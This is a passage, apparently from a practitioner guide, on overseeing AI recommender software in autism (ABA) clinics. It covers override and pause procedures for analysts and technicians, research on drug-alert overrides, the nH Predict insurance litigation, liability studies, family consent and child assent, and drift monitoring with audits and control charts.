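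Penalties for rejecting a recommendation are often informal. A chart that ranks analysts by how many suggestions they accept will discourage overrides even if nobody mentions it at a pay review. The *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* ask for a reporting system that lets staff, including technicians, flag a problem without fear of reprisal, and for feedback to whoever reported it. The feedback matters because staff stop writing down their reasons for rejecting recommendations if nobody answers, and the clinic then loses its best source of information about what the software gets wrong.

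### From rejection to correction

Suppose the software suggests that the boy move on to two pictures, and his analyst sees that the technician left the prompt column blank. A workable procedure would run as follows:

1. **Stop the change.** The suggestion disappears from the technicians' tablets immediately, and the software doesn't offer it again until new data arrive.
2. **Record the reason.** The analyst picks from a short list (bad data, missing information about the child, unsafe, wrong for this family, a better option) and adds a line of her own: "No prompts recorded, only Dana gets this result."
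3. **Set an interim plan.** The boy stays on one picture, a second adult runs the next three sessions, and the analyst looks at the results on Thursday.
4. **Look for the same fault elsewhere.** If one technician's blank column misled the software about this boy, it may have done so for every child she works with.
5. **Tell the maker.** The clinic sends the case without anything that identifies the child, and asks for a reply by a set date.
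6. **Tell the people involved.** The technician learns what to record, and the family learns of any change that reached the child before the analyst stopped it.

The list of reasons for rejecting a recommendation has to include "a better option". Otherwise, an analyst who prefers another plan will tick "bad data", and the AI system's maker will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

The interim plan needs the most care when the child could be injured. If an analyst rejects a new plan for head-banging because the boy keeps touching his jaw, she still has to decide what staff will do that afternoon. The BACB's *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020), the certification board's rules for its members, requires her to ensure, as far as she can, that his medical needs are assessed if there is any reasonable likelihood that they affect the behaviour. So the interim plan might combine the existing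 safety procedure with closer supervision and a dental appointment.

The *Practice Parameters* give the example of an analyst who receives a suggestion that goes against generally accepted standards of care. She should be able to report it to the vendor easily, through a help desk or a named specialist. The vendor should then provide documents on the system's data sources, its logic and how it reached the recommendation. A clinic can insist on this much more easily if it is in the contract.

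The maker shouldn't train the model on every override as if it were a correction. Some overrides are mistakes, and the model would learn the analysts' bad habits. In the imaginary clinic, about half of the rejected recommendations were right. A senior analyst who hasn't seen the first decision could judge a sample of overrides before the maker uses them for training.

### What a technician may do in mid-session

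The technician is often the only trained adult present when a wrong recommendation reaches a child. She needs the authority to pause the child's programme, even if she has no authority to redesign it. The simplest rule is to let her return at any time to the last step the analyst approved, but not invent a new one.

| What she notices | What she does at once | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| The boy pushes the cards away several times | Offers a break, then returns to one picture | The analyst, the same day |
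| The tablet shows a step that isn't in the written programme | Keeps to the written programme | The analyst, before the next session |
| He has a fever, limps or keeps touching his jaw | Stops teaching and tells his parent | A parent or doctor, then the analyst |
| He bangs his head harder or more often after a change | Protects him and follows the written safety plan | The on-call analyst, by phone |

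The last row is the hardest because head-banging can get worse for a while under a sound plan, and a boy who bangs his head to escape a task may do it more if the task always stops when he does. The technician could strengthen the behaviour if she abandons the plan at the first blow, but the boy could be badly hurt if she carries on regardless. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand, with the second reviewer, how many blows or what kind of injury ends the trial of the new plan, and write that limit into the plan. She should also teach staff to stop at a milder sign, such as a turned head, so that the boy doesn't have to hurt himself to make them stop.

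A clinic with sessions until seven in the evening needs an analyst on call until seven to answer technicians' calls. If nobody answers, the technician should stay on the last approved step or stop teaching, and she should not lose pay for doing so.

According to BACB's *Ethics Codes*, the current code for registered technicians took effect in January 2022. It requires technicians both to follow their supervisors' directions and to do no harm. A technician may feel that these duties conflict when a tablet displays a harmful instruction. Giving technicians a written right to pause resolves that conflict in advance.

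### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

For decades, hospital software has warned doctors about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that interact badly, and doctors override most of the warnings. A 2006 research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 49% to 96%.

Many overrides of medication alerts are sensible, but a large minority are not. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and expert reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. In a later study of inpatients, the same research group found that doctors overrode about 73% of alerts and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

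The outpatient results also show that an override rate is a poor measure of whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Many allergy alerts concern an old or mild reaction that the doctor already knows about, whereas a patient with failing kidneys may need a lower dose. A manager who saw only the override rates could not have known that one group of patients was at much greater risk.

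A low or falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the maker improves the imaginary clinic's recommender, so that only 20 of its 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. An analyst who still catches 80% of the wrong ones and still rejects 5% of the right ones will reject 16 + 49 = 65, down from 95. The total would also fall to 65 if the software stayed the same but the analyst was worn out, catching only 30 of the 60 wrong recommendations and rejecting 35 right ones. The clinic can tell these situations apart only by having someone judge samples of both the recommendations she rejected and those she approved.

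*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that rate held, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its starting level (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders the clinician had already seen. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, but the findings support the rule that a rejected suggestion shouldn't return the next morning.

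Doctors seem to accept more alerts when the alerts are sorted by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that displayed its more serious alerts differently with one that displayed all alerts alike. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

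Hospitals have also tried making an alert almost impossible to override. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of such an alert for warfarin, a blood thinner, combined with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients who needed one of the drugs got it late, and the researchers ended the trial early. Blocking an ABA recommender from suggesting forbidden procedures is much less risky than blocking the analyst, because the analyst can still write a plan herself.

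The percentages for drug alerts don't apply to an ABA clinic. A drug alert warns about a prescription the doctor has already chosen, whereas an ABA recommender proposes a change, and most of the imaginary clinic's recommendations are right. Behaviour analysts are therefore more likely to get used to accepting recommendations than to dismissing them, as doctors do with alerts. In both cases, people who receive a long run of unremarkable messages learn to respond without reading, and the remedy is to send fewer messages.

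### Targets that punish disagreement

Some employers give staff a direct reason not to override a recommendation. The best-known allegation concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient who has left hospital with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the program to deny care to people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans.

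The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before stopping, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its reply to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth accepts that he had those injuries, that his side appealed and that his plan didn't cover the care he received after the denial, but it denies doing anything wrong.

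HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's prediction or risk discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target was an average across many patients, a worker who approved an extra week for one patient would have had to cut a week from others' stays. Under such a rule, staff could formally reject a prediction, but doing so would count against them.

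UnitedHealth rejects this account. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that only medical directors decide on coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff suggest care and helps families plan for it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a medical director may sign every denial and still rarely depart from a prediction that the staff below her work hard to match.

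### Where the case stands

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. Those two rest on insurance documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight, and of pay, performance and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. It may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. The order cites a Senate investigation,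 which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that this change may have contributed to the increase, but other policies could have changed in the same period. The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

The court has not approved a class action either. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies all liability and argues that a class would be inappropriate. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September then moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October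 and invited both sides to propose other new dates, so the trial may be delayed.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of the appeals they brought, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and perhaps two reversals. People often quote the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but the appeals can't establish the overall rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The other 998 denials may still include many wrong ones.

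The same newsletter's figures for Medicare Advantage show a milder version of this problem. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged, and won more than 80% of the appeals. A right of appeal is a poor safeguard if most people never use it, even when most appeals succeed.

Other insurers face similar suits. The suit against Humana concerns the same program. A complaint against Cigna alleges that its doctors used a different system to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs have asked a California court to approve a class of three million people.

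### Therapy hours and the insurer's number

None of these cases is about ABA. ProPublica's *UnitedHealth Is Strategically Limiting Access to Critical Treatment for Kids With Autism* (2024) is the closest public account from autism care, though it describes cost-cutting by people rather than by an algorithm. It drew on internal company documents that set out plans to limit spending on ABA, partly through stricter reviews of medical necessity. An insurer with that aim could easily use a model that predicts therapy hours, and families might not find out.

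When an analyst thinks a child needs 25 hours a week and the insurer offers 15, the analyst should first record her own figure and the assessment results behind it. She shouldn't trim the request to match what the software is likely to approve, because that would hide the disagreement and avoid the refusal needed to trigger laws such as California's SB 1120. Under the certification board's Code, analysts are also supposed to advocate for the amount of service a client needs. Few patients appeal, so a clinic could prepare an appeal for every cut its analyst disagrees with and ask the family only to sign it.

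A clinic paid by the hour of therapy earns more when its recommender suggests more hours, and the families least able to manage 30 hours a week may agree because a computer seems to have calculated the number. Managers can set targets for prompt review or complete records without much risk, but they should not reward analysts for accepting recommendations or for the number of hours they prescribe.

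### Who gets blamed

Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage overrides. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found 51 American court cases in which somebody blamed software for a physical injury, few of which involved modern AI. Some plaintiffs blamed defects in software used to manage care, some sued doctors who had relied on software for a decision, and others blamed software inside devices such as surgical robots. A patient who sues the software's maker usually has to identify a specific design defect, which is hard with a complicated model, so the clinician and the hospital can be easier to sue.

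Mello and Guha suggest judging a tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely a person is to catch them, how bad the harm could be and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. They advise buyers to negotiate over who pays, because vendors' contracts often shift liability to the customer. The *Practice Parameters*, citing them, add that some state laws have left AI vendors out of the definition of a healthcare provider.

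Jurors' attitudes are easier to study than verdicts. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended the unusual dose, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected it.

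In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms made them more forgiving of the radiologist.

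Together, the experiments suggest that a clinician who rejects advice and turns out to be wrong will look worse than one who never had the advice. This could push an analyst to accept a recommendation she doubts. However, the participants read short stories about doctors and always knew that the patient had come to harm. Unlike real jurors, they heard no lawyers and decided alone. Neither experiment involved a behaviour analyst, whose client may lose time, a harm that is hard to prove in court.

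The false-alarm result suggests that records could help defend an analyst who rejects a recommendation. An analyst who writes "Rejected: all nine correct tries were with one adult, no prompts recorded" shows that she weighed the advice. The clinic can back her up by promising in writing to support reasoned overrides, even those that turn out badly, and by keeping the software's error rates from the silent trial. The same records would count against an analyst who gave no reason, or who approved a plan in six seconds.

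### Telling families and offering them another way

Under the BACB Code, informed consent covers the purpose of a service, its risks and benefits, whom to contact with a concern, and the right to decline or withdraw at any time without adverse consequences. The analyst must also take steps to confirm that the parents understand, and must obtain consent again for substantial changes when the rules require it. Starting to use software to suggest therapy hours is a substantial change to the treatment, though using it to draft one reward schedule probably isn't.

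AIC-ABA recommends that clinics explain which clients the system is meant to help and which were poorly represented in its development. A parent of a girl who doesn't speak might hear: "This program suggests next steps for teaching. It learned mostly from boys who talk, so we check its ideas for your daughter more carefully. You can tell us not to use it." This is more useful than a paragraph about algorithms deep in an intake form. AIC-ABA also calls for separate consent before a clinic uses a child's data to evaluate an AI system, with a clear explanation of what happens if the family later changes its mind.

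The *Practice Parameters* recommend a non-AI alternative for families who opt out, "when possible". That qualification could nullify the right to opt out. Behaviour analysts planned programmes without recommenders for decades, so an alternative to one nearly always exists. Making the alternative equal is harder. If families who refuse the software wait three months for an available analyst, the clinic has attached an adverse consequence to refusing. The clinic should offer them the same hours, start date and supervision, and set aside analysts' time for this before it buys the software.

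Families also need a way to object to a single decision. AIC-ABA requires an accessible process to "question, challenge, or appeal" anything that AI made or influenced. The analyst must explain how far the software influenced the decision, how to submit a concern, and how the clinic will review, document and address it. The guidance sets no deadlines and doesn't specify who should hear the appeal. A clinic could promise to phone the family within two working days and to have an analyst who took no part in the original decision decide the appeal within ten. The previous programme would continue in the meantime, unless it was unsafe.

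Parents can't challenge a decision they don't know about. A short monthly note would help: "The software suggested moving Sam to two pictures. We said no, because he still needs help from some adults." It should be in the family's own language, and a parent who doesn't read easily should get it by phone.

### A child's refusal as evidence

A four-year-old can't give informed consent, but he can show whether he is willing to take part. The Code calls this *assent* and counts both spoken and unspoken signs of it. Analysts must obtain assent "when applicable", and the Code lets a clinic or research committee decide how to assess it. Without a written standard, each technician will decide what counts as a refusal.

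The people who know the child best can help write that standard. For the boy in the juice programme, reaching for the cards or coming to the table by himself might mean yes, and pushing the cards away, turning his head or going to the door might mean no. Technicians would record refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise the software will count six refusals as six mistakes and may suggest more prompting, which means an adult takes hold of his hand just after he has pulled it away.

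If refusals are recorded, the analyst can compare them before and after a change. Suppose the boy pushed the cards away about once in ten tries with one picture, but six times in ten over the three sessions since the move to two. Before seeing those refusals, she might have thought there was a 6% chance that the move was wrong. If he is five times as likely to refuse like this after a wrong move as after a right one (an invented ratio), the odds that it was wrong rise from 6:94 to 30:94, a chance of about 24%. That is reason enough to go back to one picture and find out why he is refusing. He may find two pictures too hard, have an earache or be tired of juice.

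Adults can't simply give up on brushing a child's teeth or holding his hand beside a road when he resists. They can look for a gentler way, give him more choice about when and how, and stop more often. But when a goal, such as keeping his hands still, would mainly make him look less autistic, his refusal should usually be decisive.

The calculation is less informative when a child never refuses, because he may have given up protesting. His analyst can test this by offering him a real chance to leave the table, with something pleasant to do elsewhere, and watching whether he comes back.

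## Monitoring the quality of recommendations and stopping when it falls

Software that passed its tests can become less accurate later, for example if the clinic starts taking older children, a new form changes how technicians record prompts, or the vendor replaces the model. This change in accuracy is called *drift*. When a boy pushes the cards away, his analyst can see that one recommendation was wrong, but the clinic can't tell from his reaction that wrong recommendations have become twice as common since March. To detect drift, a clinic needs *monitoring*, which checks a recommender continuously while it is in use, and *audits*, which examine past recommendations periodically and in more depth.

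### Measures of quality and their flaws

The software records the acceptance rate automatically, so tracking it takes no extra work. As hospitals found with drug alerts, its level is a poor guide to quality, but a sudden change is worth investigating. If analysts at one site go from accepting 90% of recommendations to 98% in a month, somebody should find out whether the software, the caseload or the manager has changed.

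A blind rating gives better evidence. Each month the clinic draws a random sample of recommendations, and experienced analysts who don't treat those children judge them without knowing what the child's own analyst decided. The clinic has to draw the sample from all the software's recommendations before anyone reviews them. In the imaginary clinic, reviewers catch 48 of the 60 wrong recommendations and reject 47 right ones, so 905 recommendations reach children and 12 of those are wrong. If the clinic sampled only those 905, it would estimate the software's error rate at about 1% instead of 6%. It would also miss a decline in the software for as long as reviewers kept catching the extra errors.

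Raters also make mistakes, which can make a rise in wrong recommendations look smaller than it is. Suppose they spot 80% of wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If 6% of recommendations are wrong, the raters will mark 9.5% as wrong. If the true rate doubles to 12%, they will mark 14%, an increase of only about half. The clinic should therefore use the rate that raters mark as wrong in their first few months as its baseline, and later mix some old cases in with the new ones to check whether the raters have become stricter. Raters who see only the records will also miss whatever the technician failed to write down, so a few cases each month should include session video.

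Clients' progress matters most, but it is hard to interpret. Comparing children whose analysts accepted recommendations with children whose analysts rejected them can mislead, because the reasons for a rejection may also be related to progress. A boy whose analyst rejected a harder step because he was ill will probably learn slowly for a while, which makes the accepted recommendations look good. Another analyst may reject a suggestion because she has a better plan, which makes the software look bad. It is fairer to compare routine cases in which the clinic randomly withholds the suggestion, as it might already do to keep analysts in practice, with routine cases in which it shows the suggestion.

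Random samples contain few cases from small subgroups. If one recommendation in ten concerns a child who doesn't speak, a random monthly sample of 50 will include about five of them. Even after a year, the clinic would have only about 60 such cases, too few to estimate the error rate precisely. It can sample extra cases from small groups, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

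None of these measures counts changes the software should have suggested but didn't. Suppose the clinic runs 3,000 programmes and the software suggests changes to 1,000 of them. If 5% of the other 2,000 needed a change, the software missed 100, which is more than all its wrong recommendations. Raters could look for missed changes first in programmes whose data have stayed flat for four weeks. The sample should still include a few programmes chosen at random, because nobody can list every kind of omission in advance.

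### When the software affects its own results

A useful warning can be mistaken for a false alarm when it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted harm. Suppose a recommender predicts that a girl's head-banging will get worse, so her analyst changes the plan and the head-banging doesn't get worse. Anyone who later checks the prediction against the outcome will count the prediction as an error. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this by adding successful treatments to the records behind an existing hospital model. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions had not changed. A clinic could therefore stop using a good system.

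Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. For the share of warnings that were right, it is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall injury rate ÷ share of clients with a warning).

If the software issues warnings about 100 of 1,000 clients and 20 of those 100 are injured, the observed share is 20%. If staff who acted on the warnings prevented 30 injuries, they lowered the overall injury rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10, or 50%. The 30 is hard to estimate because it depends on how many clients would have been injured without the warnings. Estimating that takes a sound causal model with no important factor missing, and nobody can fully test whether a model meets that standard. The evidence for the method so far comes from simulations, and few ABA clinics could apply it. Blind raters mostly avoid the problem because they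 judge whether a recommendation made sense given the information available at the time.

Withholding the software's output from randomly chosen patients would also solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk. This objection is decisive for warnings about self-injury, though it is weak when the software is only helping to choose between bubbles and juice.

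The bias can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied software that warns hospital staff about sepsis. They counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A warning may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then help to confirm it. In ABA, a technician who has read that a boy is likely to have a bad week may watch him more closely and record more incidents.

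Retraining can build such effects into the next version of the model. Suppose the software agreed with analysts' decisions 80% of the time in its silent trial, when they couldn't see its recommendations, and analysts now see the recommendations and accept 90.5% of them. If the vendor counts every accepted recommendation as correct, accuracy appears to have risen by 10.5 percentage points, even though the software hasn't changed.

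The accepted recommendations also include the 12 wrong ones that reviewers missed each month. A new version will learn to repeat them, perhaps with more confidence, and a test against the same decisions will mark them as correct. For example, if analysts often miss blank prompt columns, the model will learn to treat a child whose prompts nobody recorded as ready to move on. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* makes the general case for monitoring on these grounds. Citing earlier work, it says that models in use change the data, and so their own later performance, and can become hazardous if nobody monitors them.

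The clinic can limit this by keeping two sets of cases out of training. One contains decisions that analysts made before they saw any recommendation, and the other contains cases that an expert panel has rated. The clinic should require each new version to do as well as the old one on both sets.

### What an audit of 50 cases can find

Suppose the imaginary clinic audits 50 of its 1,000 recommendations each month. At ten minutes a case, two raters need about 17 hours between them. Ten of the 1,000 recommendations could cause serious harm, and the chance that the sample includes none of the ten is about

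0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So the audit will find no serious error in about 60% of months. Even after six clean months in a row, or 300 audited cases, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, the software would have produced 60 serious errors while the audits found none.

The clinic can spread its effort better by sampling according to risk. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 40 change self-injury plans and 30 change therapy hours. Suppose eight of the ten serious errors are among these 70. If the raters take 25 cases from the 70 and 25 from the other 930, the chance of missing every serious error falls from 60% to about 2%, for the same amount of work. The clinic must then weight the results. Three errors among the first 25 and one among the second would be 8% of the sample, but the estimate for all 1,000 is

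(3/25 × 70) + (1/25 × 930) ≈ 46 wrong recommendations, or 4.6%.

However, this makes the overall rate less certain, because one more error found among the 930 would add 37 to the estimated number of errors. For the self-injury plans, a second reviewer already records her view before she sees the software's suggestion. The clinic can compare her view with the suggestion for all 40 plans every month with almost no extra work.

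### Noticing that the error rate has risen

A control chart plots each month's count of errors against a limit that the count should rarely exceed by chance. The usual limit is three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the average. If 6% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains three errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 1.68. The limit is 3 + 3 × 1.68 = 8.04, so the chart signals at nine errors or more.

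This chart almost never raises a false alarm, but it is slow. If the error rate doubles to 12%, the sample will contain nine or more errors in only about one month in seven. The clinic would wait seven months on average for an alarm, and in that time the software would make about 420 extra wrong recommendations.

A cumulative chart (often called a CUSUM, for cumulative sum) remembers earlier months. For this clinic, the rule could be

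new total = old total + errors found this month − 4,

with any negative total reset to zero. Four lies between the three errors expected at the normal rate and the six expected after a doubling. Suppose five monthly audits find 3, 2, 5, 7 and 6 errors. The totals are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 6. A clinic that acts when the total reaches four would investigate in the fourth month, although no month came close to nine errors.

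| Rule, with 50 random cases a month | False alarms if 6% stay wrong | Average wait after a rise to 9% | Average wait after a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in a month | One in 31 years | 30 months | 7.2 months |
| Eight or more errors in a month | One in 9 years | 13 months | 4.1 months |
| Cumulative total of six or more | One in 13 years | 9 months | 3.6 months |
| Cumulative total of four or more | One in 4 years | 6 months | 2.6 months |

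Much of the improvement between the first row and the last comes from tolerating more false alarms. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison, and they show that the cumulative chart detects a rise faster, especially a small one, with fewer false alarms. An ABA clinic can accept the last rule's false alarms, because each takes a few hours to check and they occur about once every four years. These figures assume that the raters are always right and that the sample is random. A clinic that samples by risk should keep a separate chart for each level of risk.

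Auditing more cases also helps. If the clinic audited 200 a month, a three-sigma chart would detect a doubling in about 60% of months, but rating the cases would take 67 hours, about half the time the clinic spends on review.

A cumulative chart shows that something has changed, but not by how much. Ansari and colleagues report that one such method, which uses patients' outcomes, became less effective in simulations as clinicians trusted the model more. This is another reason to base the chart on blind ratings.

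Some problems appear in the data before they appear in the ratings. The software can report every day how many prompts are blank, how old the clients are and how often it abstains. If blank prompts rise from 5% to 25% in a week, staff can investigate without waiting for the monthly audit.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind of oversight involves a model that predicts sepsis. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*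 that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but calls its definition of sepsis, which is based on billing codes, imprecise. Later research mostly supported the critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

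The model may have always worked less well elsewhere than where Epic tested it, rather than drifting over time. One suspected weakness was that it used antibiotic orders to make its predictions, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Whatever the cause, a hospital could have found the problem in the first few months by auditing the model on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it in a 2026 study of 227,091 patient visits and stays in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied the higher threshold from another site might miss many of its cases. At the thresholds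 that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The result also depends on what researchers count. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately instead of scoring each patient's stay as a unit, the AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. ABA clinics face the same choice. If software repeats one wrong suggestion about a girl every working day for a month, the clinic could count one error or about 20, and it should decide which before it starts counting.

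According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it. At the four sites that Wong and colleagues examined, the old version kept running silently after the switch, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. An ABA clinic could run a new version silently alongside its current one before adopting it.

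### How many providers monitor their tools

Most large hospitals now report some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of American hospitals said they used predictive AI. Of the hospitals using it, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's technology.

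These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because hospitals described their own practice, only 51% responded, and a hospital counted if it had evaluated one model once. The results also depend heavily on how evaluation is defined. Using the previous year's survey, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated a model's accuracy in 2023, while MedTech Dive reports 61% from a journal article that used the same survey. The lower figure probably counts only checks on a hospital's own data. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) notes that fewer than half of the hospitals in the same research had checked for bias.

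The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) observes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funds to monitor AI models comprehensively. It describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Small ABA clinics rarely employ the last two, so they are likely to monitor less than hospitals do.

Clinics can't assume that the maker of an AI model will monitor it after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the FDA came with plans for such monitoring. In UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), 92% of health systems said they evaluated outside AI tools before deployment, but they had no strong consensus on how to measure success. The survey covered just over two dozen leaders, and UPMC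 has developed its own testing platform.

### What the ABA guidelines ask for

Under CASP's *Practice Parameters*, a clinic's monitoring protocol should specify who is responsible, how often they check and how far outputs may vary before somebody acts. A discrepancy should lead to a review of the software's logic, data and settings. Audits should follow a schedule, with measures and benchmarks chosen in advance, and the auditors should understand both AI and ABA. Where possible, they should be independent of the vendor and publish their results.

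AIC-ABA recommends regular evaluation, for example every six months, by a team that includes someone competent in AI. High-stakes tools and tools with disappointing results need more frequent evaluation. Six months would be far too long for the imaginary clinic, because if the error rate doubled the day after an evaluation, the software would make 360 extra wrong recommendations before the next one.

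Neither group sets a threshold for action, so the clinic must choose its own. In an example from *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, staff review accuracy every quarter and revalidate the model if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. An ABA clinic might set thresholds for its cumulative total, the share of blank prompts and the share of clients older than any child in the vendor's tests. It should write them down before the software goes live, while nobody yet has a reason to argue for a higher one.

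CASP warns that software may start recommending different kinds of goals when a vendor retires an old version and automatically moves customers to a new one. It advises clinics to require notice of such retirements in their contracts, along with documents for judging the new version. That wording could leave out smaller updates, such as a new language model behind the same interface, so a clinic should ask for notice of any change that could alter a recommendation and for the right to delay it. The clinic should also record the version number with every recommendation. After each such change, it should repeat its tests and restart the control chart, since the old error rate no longer applies.

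### Deciding to stop

AIC-ABA asks behaviour analysts to have a procedure for limiting, pausing or discontinuing a system when a concern arises about its safety or accuracy. A clinic could write its triggers like this:

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| A child is hurt, or nearly hurt, after staff follow a wrong recommendation | Pause that type of recommendation for every child the same day |
| The software suggests a forbidden procedure | Pause everything, because a built-in limit has failed |
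| The cumulative total reaches four | Check the data and audit 50 more cases within a week, then pause if the rise is real |
| One group of clients has clearly more errors than the rest | Stop suggestions for that group |
| The vendor changes the model without notice, or session data stop arriving | Return to silent running until staff have repeated the tests |

Any analyst should be able to pause the software for her own clients. A senior clinician should decide whether to pause it for the whole clinic, with a deputy covering evenings and holidays. Neither the clinician nor the deputy should have a bonus that depends on the software's savings. They need a switch that works without the vendor's help, and they should test it in advance.

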